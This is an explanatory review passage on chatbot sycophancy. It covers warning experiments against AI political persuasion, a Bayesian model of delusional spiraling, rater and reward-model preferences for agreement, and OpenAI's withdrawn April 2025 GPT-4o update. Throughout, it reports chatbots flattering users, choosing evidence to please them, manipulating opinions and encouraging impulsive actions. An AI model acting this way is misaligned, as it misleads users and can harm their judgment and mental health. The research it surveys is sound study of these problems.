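Brief warnings can help people resist a chatbot that argues with them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested one in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political question before and after talking to a chatbot instructed to change it. They discussed housing with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. The chatbot argued against participants who held a clear view and took a randomly chosen side with those near the middle.

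The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced opinion change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Some participants in the second experiment also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this made little difference. The general warning reduced opinion change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the more specific warning reduced it by 3.5 points.

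The "about half" estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Measured in points instead of percentages, the combined reduction was 2.1, only a quarter of the average opinion change of 8.4 without a warning. The two calculations weight the experiments and topics differently, and the 8.4 is very imprecise, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. The work also hasn't been peer reviewed yet. Still, both calculations show a reliable reduction, which the label experiment with the agreeing chatbot did not.

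Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced the chatbot's influence without significantly reducing trust in generative AI. The sycophancy warnings lowered trust in the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence. The first trust question was about AI in general and the second was about a particular chatbot, but in neither case could the researchers have judged from changes in trust whether a warning had reduced the chatbot's influence.

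Orchinik and Rand's political warning was only a few sentences long, so brevity alone can't explain why the sycophancy labels had so little effect. The likelier reason is that Orchinik and Rand's chatbot mostly opposed the user. People already want to resist arguments against their own views, and a warning gives them grounds to do so. They have no such wish when told they were right in a quarrel. The political warning also suggested a motive, which the sycophancy labels did not.

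The subject of the conversation may also matter, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. The label paper cites a study by Marvel and Ju (2026) in which warnings failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions. A direct test would give everyone the same warning before a political conversation, then randomly assign each person a chatbot that agrees with them or one that opposes them.

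### What a perfect reasoner could do with a warning

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a warning about sycophancy would protect someone who reasons perfectly from becoming dangerously sure of strange beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. Two people to whom this happened, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept using them anyway.

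Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations about a claim that is false. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks one of two facts at random, while a sycophantic one gives whatever best supports the opinion. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the claim is true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false).

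In the simulations, a fact favors the claim 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Suppose an undecided user says she leans toward the claim and gets a supporting reply. If she thinks the chatbot is impartial, her odds are multiplied by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so her belief rises from 50% to 60%. Now suppose she knows that half of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic.

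| The user knows that half the replies are | Change in odds | New belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Made up to please her if necessary | 0.80 ÷ 0.70 = 1.14 | 53% |
| True, but selected to please her | 0.72 ÷ 0.52 = 1.38 | 58% |

Warning a user about flattery helps her discount invented evidence a lot but selected facts only a little, because a true fact is still informative even if the chatbot chose it to please her. Chandra and colleagues likewise found that informed users were more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that made things up. They suggest that selection is harder to detect.

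The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. Users who thought the chatbot was impartial became that sure half the time when it always made things up to please them. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic did so much less often, but at several levels of sycophancy they still did so more often than with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot made up evidence, their risk was highest at moderate levels because they soon noticed extreme sycophancy.

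Chandra and colleagues conclude that awareness campaigns would help but not solve the problem. Their model arguably supports a more favorable view of warnings. In the model, a user who starts undecided and understands the chatbot's strategy has at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. This limit follows from Bayes' rule and applies however long the conversation lasts. They reply, in effect, that small risks matter when there are a billion users.

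The limits of perfect reasoning don't explain the result of the label experiment. Informed users in the model heavily discounted the chatbot's agreement, but the real participants hardly changed their judgment. The participants also started from a quarrel they had lived through rather than even odds between two hypotheses, and nobody told them how often the chatbot sided with people.

### Instruction and practice

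People may need to practice noticing sycophancy instead of reading about it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues for this using inoculation theory, which holds that exposure to a weakened form of manipulation helps people resist it later. In the best-known field test, about 5.4 million YouTube users were shown 90-second videos with mild examples of manipulation techniques, and viewers became better at identifying them. Recognizing manipulation may not be enough to resist it, though, since people in the label experiment adjusted their opinion of the chatbot without reliably resisting its influence.

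Inoculation may also be poorly suited to sycophancy, because it usually prepares people for arguments against their beliefs, while a sycophantic chatbot argues for those beliefs. A more suitable exercise would have people describe a quarrel to the assistant from their own side and then from the other person's, and see whether it tells each side that they did nothing wrong.

The evidence on short courses is not encouraging so far. The label paper cites an experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025) in which a brief AI literacy lesson didn't stop people from relying too much on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested training aimed at sycophancy. Sixty people with little chatbot experience ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, first alone and then with GPT-4o. Each did two tasks before the training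 and two after.

All 60 participants watched a short video that explained sycophancy. Then 28 of them watched a video with general advice on writing clear prompts, and the other 32 watched one that taught them to watch for agreement, leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. The experiment therefore tests whether specific techniques add anything to awareness. It doesn't test whether awareness itself helps, because both groups saw the first video.

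The techniques did not make people's final rankings more accurate, though with about 30 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate gain. The assistant repeated users' wrong choices about as often as before, but it became less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had, with odds about a quarter of what the comparison group's results would predict. Some of this improvement may be a return to normal, because the trained group started with closer agreement between the user's and the assistant's order of wrong items.

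This training is meant to help the user get a less sycophantic reply, whereas a label is meant to make her discount a sycophantic one. The pilot sessions for *Invisible Saboteurs* offer some support for this approach, because the agreeing chatbot behaved much like the correcting one when people revealed little of what they believed. The bakery owner can ask how long her savings will last without saying that she expects them to last a year. Hiding her view of a quarrel is harder. Even if she described it as a dispute between two strangers, she would still decide what to tell the chatbot about each of them.

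## How users' approval shapes the models

The bakery owner can word her question so that a chatbot has less to agree with, but the company that trains the chatbot has far more control over how agreeable it is. Companies train chatbots partly on what people like. If people prefer agreeable answers, their ratings can make the next version of the model more agreeable, and users of that version then provide the next round of ratings.

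### From ratings to training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of good answers written by people or other models, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores, called rewards, depend on whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it, among other things.

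People can't score every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would choose. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and developers usually assume that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B is the logistic function of the difference:

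P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is 73%.

Suppose the bakery owner asks whether her savings will last a year. A correct, critical answer gets a reward of 1.0. A wrong answer that agrees with her would get only 0.6, but raters like agreement, which adds 0.5 and brings it to 1.1. By the formula, raters would choose the wrong answer about 52% of the time. Training favors the answer with the higher reward, so even this slight preference could teach the model to give the wrong answer nearly every time. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, which makes the real shift smaller.

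If agreement added only 0.3, the correct answer would win by 0.1, even though the raters still liked agreement. A wrong answer that agrees with the user wins only if raters like agreement more than they dislike errors, and they can't penalize an error they don't notice.

### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence that raters reward agreement in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer.

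The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.24, roughly half the bonus in the bakery example.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It gave a persuasive sycophantic answer a higher score than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. That comparison favored the sycophantic answer, which the researchers had picked from 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also chose truthful answers less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and people who did might have favored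 agreement more.

Using this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's training, but two of the three kinds measured decreased when the researchers used the reward model only to pick the best of up to 32 answers. The reward model gave higher scores to agreement in some cases, but also to qualities that worked against agreement.

Later work separates warranted agreement from sycophancy. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim needed correcting. They examined three datasets, including HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used.

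| Compared with the other answer, the preferred one was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| "More" minus "less", invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Not counting ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with valid claims.

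The bottom row is more worrying, but only for Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers. HH-RLHF came from crowdworkers playing the part of a user, and Community Alignment, which was designed to capture differences in values, came from annotators in five countries. Perhaps people favor unwarranted agreement most when the assistant is agreeing with them, but this is only a guess, because the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions.

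Pressure toward agreement comes not only from raters but also from the language models that developers use as judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges instructed to reward values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the judges were instructed to play those values down. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

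### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference training, which adjusts a model toward the answers people choose, may contribute less to sycophancy than researchers have often assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Most of the increase in social sycophancy, as measured on one benchmark, came before preference training.

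| Social sycophancy score (%) | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from general text | 41.2 | 52.9 | 47.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 76.6 | 83.9 | 74.5 |
| After preference training | 74.2 | 87.9 | 73.7 |
| Final model | 74.5 | 86.8 | 74.0 |

Yang and colleagues used two other benchmarks, one on agreement with opinions and one on abandoning correct answers. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase came after preference training, when OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose by 11.7 points in a stage meant to reward verifiably correct answers.

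In the preference data for all three models, the answers people preferred were more sycophantic on average than the ones they rejected, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. But supervised fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples and included the most sycophantic datasets.

Human approval may still be partly responsible, because many of the fine-tuning examples were written by larger models that had been through preference training. A small model can pick up agreeableness from a larger one that learned it from raters. The results may also not apply to the much larger models that most people use. Sharma and colleagues had likewise found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. They argued that this training would have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalized it. Approval may therefore matter partly because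 it preserves sycophancy that models acquire earlier.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began withdrawing it. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including to memory and to how the company used feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

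This could happen without any change in the main signal. Suppose the correct, critical answer about the bakery scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while the wrong, agreeing answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on main signal / thumbs | Correct, critical answer | Wrong, agreeing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

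The wrong answer overtakes the correct one once thumbs ratings count for more than about 36% of the total. A developer who raised their weight in small steps could see little change at first and then a large one.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version so that the company could compare their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later described this as the wrong decision.

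Users immediately complained about being told they were geniuses, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and called it manipulation.

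In explaining the withdrawal, OpenAI cited irritating compliments but also said the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and risky behavior. Because the company had these other reasons to act, the episode shows that some users disliked the flattery, but not that most did.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer, perhaps before the user has had time to tire of compliments. The A/B test relied on aggregate figures, which could also have hidden a minority who strongly disliked the update. People who saw other users' conversations online were onlookers, who tend to notice flattery more quickly. OpenAI's accounts don't show which explanation matters most.

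### Whether people come back

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they would be more willing to use an agreeing assistant again, but the researchers didn't observe whether they did. OpenAI could observe whether users came back, and four of its employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who tested the April update were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

This is the most direct evidence here that a more flattering chatbot can bring people back, but the article gives neither figures nor the length of the test. The update also changed more than flattery, so people may have returned because ChatGPT remembered more about them.

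The result also raises a problem for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If the update led more users to return each day, as well as improving immediate ratings, a company that measured satisfaction by whether users return might still have released it. OpenAI's spokesperson said that users' return shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But people could also return for the compliments, or because they have come to depend on the chatbot.

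After a conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann had participants choose whether a later one should use the same chatbot or a different one, and carried out one of these choices for a randomly selected 1% of participants. This measure falls between a stated intention and an observed return. Overall, 65% chose the same chatbot. Participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to do so if they had used the more sycophantic version, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's A/B test, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were making decisions for pay, and a chatbot that only encouraged them was less useful for that.

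Longer studies don't necessarily measure whether people come back either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a monthlong study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people were recruited to use ChatGPT every day as part of the task. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but people who were already lonely or distressed may have used it more. Participants in the three-week comparison of agreeing and neutral assistants were also told when to talk to theirs. A better test would randomly assign people an agreeing or a default assistant for several months, let them use it whenever they liked, and count their visits.

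### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o for most users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users said it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from nine days of the #Keep4o protest. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for things like work. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

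Users also protested for reasons other than flattery. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, paraphrases a user who had valued GPT-4o for its sharp critiques of fiction and complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes both people who missed a companion and people who thought the new model reasoned badly. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger set of posts. Its biggest group of themes, which accounted for about 30% of the posts that could be classified, concerned users' experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in the company.

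Still, the two episodes suggest that flattery raises approval only up to a point, and that users differ in how much they accept. After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI went back to its March version of GPT-4o, which chief executive Sam Altman also considered too sycophantic. Some users had rejected the more flattering April update, and others later rejected a model that was less flattering than the March version. The limit is consistent with Naveed and Fain's ratings, in which approval leveled off.

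OpenAI acknowledged in April that a single default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users, and it later let people choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". This should reduce complaints, but it also lets the people who most want agreement choose more of it.

Users' approval also influences companies through their business goals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

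### How flattering newer models are

If competition for approval steadily made chatbots more flattering, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by sending the 60 standard opening messages from their decision experiment, each stating a leaning, to 54 other models from eight companies.

Every model flattered and agreed with users on average, and gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has risen only slightly since 2024, and the rise was not statistically significant. Even if the rise were real and continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot.

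Participants in the experiment also preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, rating it 0.18 points more useful and 0.12 points more enjoyable on five-point scales. A company can therefore win approval by making a model more helpful. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set flattery at about the level users like.

The comparison dates from the spring of 2026 and covers only first replies to questions about decisions like saving or sharing money. It can't show how the models respond after several rounds of pressure or in a conversation about a quarrel. The messages also came without any history, whereas many assistants now store information about their users. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An assistant with information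 about its user may therefore agree more than the comparison suggests, even if the model is no more sycophantic than its predecessors.
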